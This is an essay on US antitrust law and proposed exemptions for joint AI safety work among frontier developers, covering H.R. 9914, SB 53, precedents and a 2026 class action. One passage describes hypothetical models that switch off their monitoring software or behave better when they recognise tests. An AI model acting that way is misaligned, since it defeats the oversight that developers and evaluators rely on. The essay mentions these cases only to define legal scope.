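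The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent the injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Harm to customers would not be a separate ground, so if a delay served only safety and did reduce the risks, the Attorney General could not stop it merely for making AI services more expensive.

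Suppose two developers have unreleased models that can find flaws in the software of power stations. They agree to withhold both models for 60 days while engineers repair the software. They can begin the delay once they have sent notice. If a customer sues, the developers must prove that the delay was for security, which will be difficult if one of them was behind schedule and needed the time to catch up. The Attorney General might argue that the delay increases the danger because a foreign lab is about to release a similar model and the power stations need the American models for defence.

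An earlier version, which Schiff and Banks offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July, was less favourable to companies (Congressional Record, 2026). It protected exchanges of information or assistance for the purpose of coordinating a delay, while the 23 July text protects the agreement itself. It also withheld immunity whenever the Attorney General "determines" that companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. The later text replaces the Attorney General's determination with conditions that the parties must argue in court.

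H.R. 9914 was referred to the House Judiciary Committee on 23 July and had seen no further action by late August 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The prospects of the defence-bill version are harder to judge. The Senate ordered the July amendment to lie on the table, so senators had not adopted it but could still take it up later. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before later negotiations. The administration has shown little enthusiasm for a broader exemption. Law360 reports that it dismissed the AI companies' own request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

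### The six risks compared with SB 53

The bill covers six risks: foreign theft or misuse of AI, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of oversight, self-improvement and unauthorised access. Its definition differs from SB 53's in almost every element.

| Element | Bill in Congress | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | "Potential" to cause a listed result | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
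| Deaths and serious injuries | No minimum | More than 50 |
| Property loss | No minimum | More than $1 billion, as an alternative |
| Number of incidents | No limit | One |
| Models | Any AI | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Weapons | Substantially facilitating chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | Expert-level assistance with the first four |
| Cyberattacks | Offensive cyber weapons, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Attacks by an unsupervised model |
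| Loss of control | Substantially reducing the ability of responsible people to oversee or stop the AI | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Self-improvement | Covered if it creates a substantial risk of certain other listed results | Not listed |
| Foreign theft, distillation or use | Covered if it significantly threatens national security | Not listed |
| Unauthorised access | Covered if it benefits a listed country or creates a substantial risk of another listed result | Not listed |
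| Other crimes | Not listed | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model |
| Public information | No exclusion | Excluded |

The bill replaces SB 53's numerical thresholds with words such as "substantially" and "significant". Two companies could therefore discuss a small model that helps a novice make a nerve agent, even if its developer used far less computing power than SB 53's threshold. They would not have to predict how many people the weapon might kill.

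The bill would also cover the gang that uses a model to attack electricity companies, although that attack falls outside SB 53 because the gang supervises the model. The malicious code is probably an "offensive cyber weapon", a term the bill does not define, and electricity is critical infrastructure. The bill would apply whether the gang caused $2 billion in damage in one night or across 40 attacks.

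Under the bill's loss-of-control provision, a substantial reduction in the ability to monitor a model is enough, without deaths, property damage or the risk of a disaster that SB 53 requires. The provision could therefore cover a model that often switches off its monitoring software in a developer's tests. It also protects evaluators' work, so it could cover a model that recognises tests and behaves better while taking them.

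This provision would cover self-improvement only if it created a substantial risk of another danger, such as weapons development or loss of oversight. A company could not rely on it merely because it used its model to write code for the next one. The drafters narrowed this part from the July 13 amendment, which had required only a "reasonable risk".

The foreign provision applies to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and to organisations that they own, control or direct. It covers the theft and distillation of AI, and AI that those countries train or deploy themselves. It is less clear whether the provision covers distillation by a private company. A White House official has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of distilling an Anthropic model. If American developers exchanged evidence about this, they might have to show that the Chinese government directed Moonshot. They could also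 rely on the provision for unauthorised access, but would then need to show a substantial risk of another listed result or a benefit to a listed country. Distillation by an ordinary American start-up would not qualify by itself.

SB 53 is broader than the bill in at least one area. Suppose an unsupervised model imitates executives by phone and tricks a bank into transferring $1.5 billion. The risk of such a theft can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The theft probably falls outside the bill, because the model used no weapon and did not disrupt the bank's operations, and its user could still switch it off. The July 13 amendment included effects on "national economic security" in its infrastructure provision, but the bill omits those words, which makes a purely financial loss even harder to include.

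### Whether the older definitions suit this purpose

The bill's sponsors did not use SB 53's definition, although it had been law for more than six months. That is some evidence that the definition suits antitrust law poorly, but they may have started from another draft. In May 2025, four months before California enacted SB 53, the Law Reform Institute drafted an exemption for "frontier model risk". The operative provision that Felstead quotes covered information and assistance but not coordinated delay. The Institute later gave the sponsors its views on the July 2026 bill, which it supports.

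The bill's drafters borrowed definitions from federal statutes, not from SB 53. They took some terms from the 2015 cybersecurity law, and their definitions of artificial intelligence and of the listed countries from defence legislation. A federal exemption built this way does not depend on a state law surviving. The borrowing also shows that defining a bill's terms by reference to existing law is an ordinary drafting technique.

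Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have supported different terms for different purposes. In June 2026 they wrote the draft federal AI law described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Both then joined H.R. 9914, the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They may not have chosen the wording of either text, but supporting both makes sense. A law that imposes duties needs a threshold so that companies know when they must act, but competitors often need to cooperate before anyone can tell whether a danger has reached that threshold.

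The numerical thresholds cause the clearest difficulty. An engineer who finds a new way around a model's safeguards cannot reliably estimate whether it will cause 40 injuries or 60. If antitrust protection depended on the answer, the engineer would have to investigate alone before warning anyone. But removing the thresholds removes some of the certainty that supporters want. Lawyers may disagree about whether a danger is "significant", and under the bill a company that chooses the wrong interpretation could owe treble damages.

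Congress could adapt SB 53's definition by deleting its thresholds for casualties, property damage and computing power. The definition would still exclude cyberattacks that people supervise, and so would leave out much of the criminal hacking that companies now have reason to warn each other about. To include those attacks, Congress would also have to rewrite the list of ways harm can occur, and little of California's definition would remain.

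## The case against giving safety definitions special weight in antitrust

Some opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI safety work think judges can already distinguish a joint safety test from a cartel, so Congress doesn't need to change the law. Others think companies would use any legal category called "safety" to protect agreements that hurt customers and start-ups. Three older cases bear on these objections, as does one that AI subscribers brought in September 2026.

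### Whether existing law is enough

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of November 2026 is the best available sample of expert opinion. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts to imagine that competing AI firms agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. It asked whether antitrust law should treat this as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The experts could answer either that existing principles can already separate genuine, narrow safety cooperation from naked restraints, or that such agreements carry obvious legal risk whatever their motive, so companies need an exemption or official guidance.

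Of the seven respondents the Chamber quotes, two rejected special treatment altogether. One of them wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect society. Four others opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The seventh would accept "an exemption or guidance", but only to stop companies from increasingly coordinating without rules. According to the Chamber, "virtually no one" wanted Congress to write a special exemption for AI.

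One respondent warned that Congress might write rules that new technology soon makes obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem and ordered annual reviews of their definition of a frontier model. If Congress copied the current definition into antitrust law, it would need a similar review process. Otherwise, the limits on lawful cooperation would stay the same while the models changed.

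But the panel is fairly weak evidence. The answers are anonymous, and the Chamber chose the respondents and published no vote count. It asked only about coordinated delay, the riskiest form of joint safety work, so someone who opposed an exemption for a joint pause might accept one for urgent warnings about bioweapons. The second position also combined exemptions with guidance, which most respondents saw as very different. None of the quoted answers mentions the bill in Congress or the definitions in the frontier AI laws.

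In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, makes the related argument that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In Miller's view, several existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight, so a company could choose more oversight for a riskier project without Congress having to define safety for every project.

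Two research organisations that favour free markets have asked for guidance instead of an exemption. In 2026, the Department of Justice and the FTC opened a public inquiry into replacing their withdrawn guidelines on competitor collaboration. In its comments, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about four kinds of AI collaboration that it considers often good for competition, including standards and safety testing. Both requests suggest that even people who trust the existing law find it hard to predict.

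Supporters of an exemption reply that legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation long before any court rules. One of the Chamber's respondents accepted this drawback, seeing little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions".

### Why a real danger is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to defending a joint slowdown on safety grounds. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding by barring members from discussing fees until a client had selected an engineer. A client who disliked the fee could start again with another engineer, but could not compare bids. The ban covered both simple and complicated projects, and both experienced and inexperienced clients.

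The Supreme Court called the engineers' safety argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not deny that bad engineering kills people, but it observed that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm, and that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". On this view, legislators have to remedy dangerous competition, because judges cannot let an industry decide for itself that it should compete less.

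Coordinated delay in AI fits this precedent closely. A company that says racing to release models makes them dangerous makes much the same argument as the engineers did. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The difference in scale is real, but a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the safety defence. An AI company would have to persuade a judge that the number of possible victims changes the rule.

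A statutory definition of catastrophic risk would not help much with that argument. It could establish that a danger is serious, but the engineers lost because they responded to a danger by agreeing not to compete, not because the danger was trivial. Two developers could prove that a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent and still have no defence for an agreement to delay their products.

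The precedent threatens companies much less if they only compare test results. If four developers exchange their methods for measuring biological risk, each can still set its own prices and launch date, so the exchange suppresses little competition that they would have to justify. The Court also accepted that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition. A published safety test could promote competition by helping customers compare models.

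Felstead also cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the per se rule against limiting output. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college football teams must agree on some things before they can play each other. It then struck down the limits on televised games. AI companies would struggle to use this exception to the per se rule, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' agreement.

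### The suspicion that safety is a cover

On 15 September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He said they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published his essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, three days earlier, but Ferguson did not name Anthropic and was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

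Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes Ferguson as doubting the companies' sincerity. Asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption is poor evidence of insincerity, however. A company that feared its own technology might also want both, because regulation takes time to write and an exemption could cover the interval. But an exemption can harm customers even if the people who asked for it are sincere. Leading companies might honestly overestimate the danger of new models partly because delay would suit them.

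The administration made a similar argument in October when it accused the companies of "moat-digging." Regulation can create a moat if compliance costs about the same for every company, because a large developer can spread the cost over more sales. California's current law is a weak example, since its most demanding duties apply only to large developers. An exemption for common standards could do more harm, because large developers could agree on expensive tests that no legislature had approved.

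Huamani reports that President Trump had questioned why industry leaders wanted regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Ferguson feared that the same companies would use regulation to protect themselves. Both could be right, because rules that forbade the most capable models would hurt the leaders, while rules that mainly required expensive paperwork might help them.

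Some critics would allow the talks but reject the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they regard as real leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A pause benefits a leading company more than one about to overtake it, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

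Opposition in the Senate comes partly from the president's own party. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. He worried that they could collude and stifle competition.

A safety definition could hide collusion. Suppose four developers plan to release better models in March but agree to wait until September because the new models might help novices make biological weapons. They don't discuss prices, but with no better model on sale, each has little reason to cut the price of its old one, and a developer that was behind schedule gains six months to catch up. If an exemption covered all work to manage "catastrophic risk" as California defines it, the companies could cite their own forecast that the risk was foreseeable and material. Outsiders could not easily check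 that forecast without access to the models.

Supporters would answer that the companies should have to prove their case, as the bill in Congress requires. This answer is fairly strong once a case reaches court and the plaintiffs can read internal messages. It is weaker before then, because customers may never learn why the new models were late.

Advance notice partly addresses that weakness. If companies must name the danger before they start a delay, they cannot invent it after someone sues. The government can also compare the stated danger with the length of the delay and ask why a two-week software repair requires a six-month delay. But the notice in the bill is confidential, so this check depends on officials having the time and expertise to make it. An independent evaluator could help by confirming the test results, but someone would have to make sure the evaluator did not get most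 of its income from the companies.

### When rivals write the safety standard

Companies can also collude by using a technical standard to exclude a competitor's product, as steel companies did in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). A panel of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the main American electrical code, had recommended allowing plastic tubing for electrical wires. The steel companies recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the association's 1980 annual meeting and spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

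The steel companies said that burning plastic could release toxic fumes. This safety argument concerned a real property of the material, and the association's rules allowed the companies to recruit new members. A jury still found that they had restrained trade unreasonably and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which was then tripled by law.

The steel companies claimed immunity under the *Noerr* doctrine, which comes from a 1961 case and protects competitors who jointly ask a government to act. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not protect companies with an economic interest that exercised decision-making power inside a private standards body. They could be liable for the effect the standard had by itself in the market. The Court added that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgment and set through procedures that prevent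 biased members from controlling the result.

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google jointly ask Congress for strict regulation or an antitrust exemption, the doctrine generally protects their request, even if it would help them against competitors. Ferguson may have good reason to distrust the request, but that would not normally make it illegal under antitrust law. The companies lose this protection when they meet privately and write a rule that takes effect without any government decision.

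The closest AI equivalent would be a standard that excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Large developers with closed models might agree that a safe model must allow its developer to switch off every copy. This requirement would reduce the danger of losing control of a model, one of the routes to catastrophic risk in the California and New York laws. It would also rule out every open-weight model, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. As with the plastic tubing, the standard could address a real danger and still protect the companies that wrote it from competition.

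The comparison with the electrical code is limited because cities and states routinely made that code law, so a product excluded from it lost access to much of the market. No American state automatically adopts standards written by AI developers, and customers could still buy a model that failed one. Developers would face more pressure to comply if cloud providers or insurers refused to work with those that did not.

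Both supporters and opponents of joint standards can draw on *Allied Tube*. It suggests how to design a process that a court would respect, for example by giving outside scientists most of the votes and letting start-ups and open-weight developers object before a decision. A definition of catastrophic risk could help keep such a process on topic, but it could not show that the process was fair.

### How carmakers slowed down pollution controls

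The 1969 case *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* comes closest to a dispute over the speed of technical progress. The Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. In public, the companies presented their joint programme as cooperation against smog. They shared patents royalty-free and allegedly agreed to announce new technology together and install it only on set dates.

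One alleged agreement concerned exhaust controls in California. In 1964, the carmakers told state officials that they could not fit the equipment before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from independent manufacturers, so the law would require controls on the 1966 models. Faced with this outside competition, the carmakers soon found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment, which showed that the technology had not required so long a delay.

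The companies settled before trial without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement as a binding order called a consent decree. The decree prohibited agreements that restrained a company's decisions about when to install pollution controls. It also banned exchanges of confidential information about company plans and applied research, but not basic research. Because no court ruled on whether the allegations were true, the case shows what the government was prepared to challenge but does not bind later courts.

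The facts uncomfortably resemble the situation in AI. Four large companies had a public-spirited reason to cooperate, understood the technology better than the government did, and allegedly used joint technical work to agree on a slower pace. The European Commission's 2021 case against German carmakers over diesel exhaust was similar.

But the carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that made their products cleaner, which would have left Californians breathing more polluted air. AI companies propose delaying products that might be dangerous, so the delay might protect the public even though customers would have to wait. This difference matters for policy but helps the companies less in court, where they would still have to show a benefit to competition under *Professional Engineers*.

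An agreement among AI developers to hold back safeguards would more closely match the carmakers' alleged conduct. Suppose one company has a filter that is better at blocking help with bioweapons but slows the model and annoys customers. The leading developers might agree that none of them will use it until all of them do. They could then tell regulators that a weaker filter is the industry's best practice. Their discussions would clearly concern catastrophic risk as California defines it, yet their agreement would make a catastrophe more likely.

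The carmakers' case also complicates a common reply to the collusion objection, which is that companies can share test results as long as they do not limit output (what they produce and sell, including new models). The carmakers' patent-sharing weakened competition without any explicit limit on output, because a company had less to gain from inventing better equipment if its rivals would receive the invention free. The reply still works well for most warnings, because each developer that receives one can fix its model and release it whenever it likes.

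The distinction therefore needs a third category for safeguards. Telling other developers that a model gives dangerous help with viruses does little to reduce competition. If developers shared every new safeguard, good ones would spread faster, but each developer could have less incentive to build a better one. For the most serious risks, faster spread probably matters more than the commercial incentive, especially because many of the people at risk are not customers. For ordinary reliability, which customers will pay for, competition is more likely to improve the product.

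The 1969 case also gives some support to requiring notice. The alleged conspiracy lasted about 15 years before the government sued. If the companies had been required to tell the Department of Justice whenever they agreed on installation dates, officials could have asked much earlier why all four needed the same date.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

The class action of 18 September 2026 over the alleged slowdown agreement puts the collusion objection before a court. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California.

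The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They write that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Role in the plaintiffs' case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Senior employees of several leading developers acknowledge "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Coordination begins to take shape |
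| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay and asks for a narrow waiver | Offer |
| 12 September | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind respond in agreement | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an exemption or legislation | Intent to proceed despite the legal risk |
| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Confirmation that the companies were already cooperating |

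The speed of the response supports the plaintiffs' account. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. But the speed also has an innocent explanation. A prominent rival had published an essay about human safety, and journalists and employees would have expected the other executives to respond.

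The plaintiffs could draw support from *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), though it is a much older kind of case. A Texas cinema company asked eight film distributors to impose minimum ticket prices, sending each the same letter with all eight listed as recipients. The distributors then made substantial changes in line with its demands. The Supreme Court allowed a finding of conspiracy without direct proof that the distributors had promised each other anything. It was enough that they knew of the plan for joint action and took part in it.

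Amodei's essay was more public and less precise than that letter. The cinema company named prices, but an endorsement of a "slower pace" doesn't specify how much slower, for how long or for which models. Without such terms, no company could easily tell whether another had broken the supposed agreement. The companies can also argue that their statements were part of a political campaign for regulation. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the leading case on this issue, plaintiffs cannot rely on parallel conduct alone and must plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

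Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it shows contact between the companies before the essay appeared. Its value depends on what they were working on. Several weeks spent comparing tests for dangerous capabilities would be weaker evidence than several weeks discussing release dates. A court would also have to separate the slowdown from Altman's other promises, because a company can copy a rival's testing policy without agreeing to delay a product. For example, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

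The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. A civil case does not require proof that the companies knew they were breaking the law, so this evidence mainly suggests that the executives saw their plan as a joint one. If asking for permission counts against a company, lawyers may advise executives to stop asking publicly, and officials would then learn less about what the companies want to do. The plaintiffs say, however, that they do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an exemption from the government.

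The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so a safety definition is of limited use as a defence. Even if the companies proved that every danger in Amodei's essay meets California's definition of catastrophic risk, they would not have answered the claim that they agreed to compete less. An exemption covering the agreement itself could give them a defence, but Congress has not enacted one.

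The subscribers may find it hard to prove their losses. They argue that slower progress makes their paid subscriptions less valuable, so to calculate damages they would need to estimate how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement, and how much more those models would have been worth to them. But they are customers of the companies they are suing, unlike the farmers who sued carmakers for smog damage to their crops after the 1969 settlement. A federal appeals court held that the farmers could not recover antitrust damages because they were outside the market in which the alleged conspiracy took place.

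The case was eleven weeks old at the start of December 2026, and news coverage had reported no ruling. Defendants usually respond first with a motion to dismiss, which here would test whether the public statements plausibly describe an agreement. If the judge dismissed the case on that ground, the court would not decide whether a proven agreement to slow down for safety is lawful. If the judge allowed the case to continue, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages, including any about what the companies discussed before 12 September.

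## What legal force the definitions could have in antitrust law

None of the frontier AI laws gives developers immunity from antitrust law. Section 5(c) of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), makes the Act's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". It also preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", which include a customer's right to sue for treble damages. Section 1424 of the final RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has almost the same wording. Even without these clauses, neither state could have exempted a company from the Sherman Act just by declaring it exempt, because federal law prevails over state law.

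The EU AI Act has no general clause about competition law. The nearest equivalent is Recital 45, which accompanies the Act's list of banned AI practices. Under that recital, the Act should not affect practices that EU law already prohibits, including under competition law. Article 74 also requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to annually send competition authorities any information that may interest them. In any case, Article 101 is part of an EU treaty, which an ordinary EU regulation such as the Act cannot override.

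A definition from one of these laws could still matter in an antitrust dispute if a court, an agency, another statute or a contract gave it effect. Suppose two leading developers each have an unreleased model. Each gives the other's biology team access to a version of its model with most safeguards removed. For six weeks, the teams give both models the same laboratory problems and measure how much each helps a novice make a dangerous virus. They share the scores and publish the method, and each company decides alone whether and when to release its model. Both teams inevitably learn something about the rival's next product.

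### Immunity through state action

A state can sometimes protect private companies from federal antitrust law through state-action immunity. The Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop states from replacing competition with regulation. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), companies that act under such regulation can share the state's immunity if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do.

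In *Midcal*, California required wine producers to set resale prices and punished wholesalers who charged less. The policy was clear, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable, so the Court treated the scheme as private price-fixing under a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" and refused immunity.

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) extended the supervision requirement to an official body. Practising dentists held most seats on the state's dental board. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates needs state supervision, as a private group would. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be active in the market.

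The joint biological test would fail both parts of the *Midcal* test. SB 53 does not authorise competitors to act together, and the legislature found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". That finding makes it hard to argue that the legislature wanted less competition. No California official can veto an agreement between two companies. New York's new office has broader powers, but the RAISE Act does not give it that one.

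California could pass a law that met the test for immunity. The law might authorise developers to agree on how to test for catastrophic risk, and require an official to approve each agreement after considering its effect on competition. The immunity would then cover only agreements about risks that fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Company engineers could draft the tests, but because of the dental case, someone independent of the companies would have to decide whether to approve the agreement. The state would also need staff who understood virology and the market for AI models.

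California could more easily exempt safety work from its own antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, and New York could more easily exempt it from the Donnelly Act. Either legislature could refer to its existing definition of catastrophic risk. The Sherman Act would still apply, so an exemption would block only claims under state law. Those claims matter most to indirect purchasers, who bought from someone other than the companies they accuse. Federal law generally bars them from collecting damages, whereas California allows it. If a hospital bought diagnostic software that another company had built on one of the two models, the hospital could probably collect damages only under state law.

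### Evidence of purpose and the developers' own agreement

Without immunity, the developers would have to defend the test under the rule of reason. Courts applying that rule consider purpose mainly because it helps them predict effects. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court said that good intentions do not save a harmful restraint, but that knowing the intentions can help a judge interpret the facts.

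SB 53 would help the developers explain why they gave a rival access to their unreleased models, because it requires each of them to publish how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to do so. A judge who did not know about this requirement might suspect that the developers mainly wanted to learn about each other's products. Under *Professional Engineers*, however, they could not use the danger of biological weapons to excuse a loss of competition.

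The definition could be more useful when the plaintiff argues that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked as well. If the teams exchanged only the results of biological tests, the plaintiff would struggle to identify anything unnecessary. If they also compared how well the models wrote advertising copy, the plaintiff could point out that that comparison had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

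The developers can produce some of this evidence in advance by writing a scope clause into their agreement. Copying the definition word for word would cause a problem, because the definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" and the teams are running the test to find out whether there is one. SB 53's list of framework topics has more suitable wording, "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The clause could limit the teams to such capabilities involving biological weapons. It should also forbid them to discuss prices, customers or release dates, since a conversation about a genuine biological danger can easily turn to the model's release date.

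A scope clause does not bind a court or a customer who sues, but it gives company lawyers a rule to enforce, and a judge can compare it with the engineers' messages. But if the engineers discussed launch dates despite the clause, the plaintiff could use it to show that the companies knew the engineers should not.

### Registering a research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would give the biological test more protection than a scope clause alone would. Its definition of a joint venture, which Felstead reproduces, includes experimentation, the "testing of models" and the exchange of research information. Congress wrote those words long before modern AI and probably meant physical models, but the biological test would still count as experimentation. Felstead thinks jointly designing tests of this general kind would probably qualify under this definition.

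The Act's guarantee of rule-of-reason treatment also applies when a plaintiff sues under a similar state law. Developers that also want the Act's limit on damages must notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement. In the notification, they name the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives, and the government publishes a short notice. Filing does not mean the agencies have approved the venture, and they can still challenge it.

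The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification. If customers proved a loss of $40 million from that conduct, the developers would owe $40 million in damages instead of $120 million, plus interest and legal costs. Defendants that win can recover their legal fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

The definition could have a practical effect because the stated objectives help determine what the notification covers. The developers could describe their objective as testing for biological capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If they later began comparing how persuasive their models were, a plaintiff could argue that the notification did not cover the comparison and claim treble damages. An objective such as "AI safety" would cover more work, but the parties might have to argue about what it meant.

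The Act excludes some conduct however well the developers draft their objectives. It excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales, prices, marketing or distribution unless the research reasonably requires them. A release date is arguably information about marketing or distribution, so the teams should keep it out of their reports. The Act also excludes agreements that divide up markets or, with narrow exceptions, restrict what the participants sell or what other research they do. It would not protect an agreement between the two developers to delay release until both models had passed the tests, even if the tests had revealed a serious danger.

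The developers might later want to turn their test into an industry standard. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to standards development organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them. So two companies that used a standards meeting to agree on release dates could not rely on the organisation's notification.

### The inquiry into new guidelines

The antitrust agencies could give a definition some force through new guidelines, without waiting for Congress. They opened an inquiry into such guidelines on 23 February 2026, with comments due by 24 April. In its announcement, the FTC asked about new technologies and business models, such as algorithmic pricing and data sharing, but did not mention AI safety. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson complained that the previous administration's withdrawal of the old guidelines had left "millions of businesses in the dark". Seven months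 later he warned against antitrust exemptions for AI companies. The two positions are compatible because an exemption changes the law, while guidance explains how the agencies will apply it.

The withdrawn guidelines, issued in 2000, had two "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally presume that cooperation was lawful. The general zone covered competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20%. The other covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would help frontier developers. He is probably right about the general zone, but the research zone might have covered the biological test if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were doing comparable work separately. It would not have covered a venture among all the leading companies.

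Three comments on the inquiry discuss AI safety, including the one from the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Abbott (2026), a Mercatus Center researcher and former FTC general counsel, wrote *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* that uncertainty has discouraged joint testing of unreleased models.

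| Comment | Requested protection | AI safety work it mentions | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbott | Safe harbours or presumptions of legality | Common test methods, terms for reporting incidents, safeguards against dangerous content | No agreements on prices, output or customers; no use of safety as a pretext |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Safe harbour for safety and security | Cybersecurity, attacks on safeguards, hallucinations | Abbott's exclusions; federal technical benchmarks |
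| International Center for Law & Economics | Safe harbour for research below a 25% combined market share | Joint model evaluations, sharing cyber-threat intelligence | No protection for per se illegal agreements |

None of these commenters asks the agencies to adopt the California, New York or EU definitions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute instead suggests benchmarks from two federal bodies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a classification of attacks on AI systems. Both could help companies decide what to share about a new way around a model's safeguards. They are less suited to measuring how much a model helps a novice grow a virus, since the novice may not need to attack the model.

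A definition of serious risk might also help narrow the institute's proposal, which would cover hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) even though accuracy is a matter of ordinary product quality. Guidance limited to the kinds of danger California lists would exclude most hallucinations but still cover the biological test.

Abbott's proposal fits the test well. It would protect research done before a product goes on sale if the participants keep unrelated sensitive information behind firewalls and remain free to compete. A market-share limit fits less well because two of the largest developers might exceed 25% of sales of advanced AI services, depending on how the agencies defined the market.

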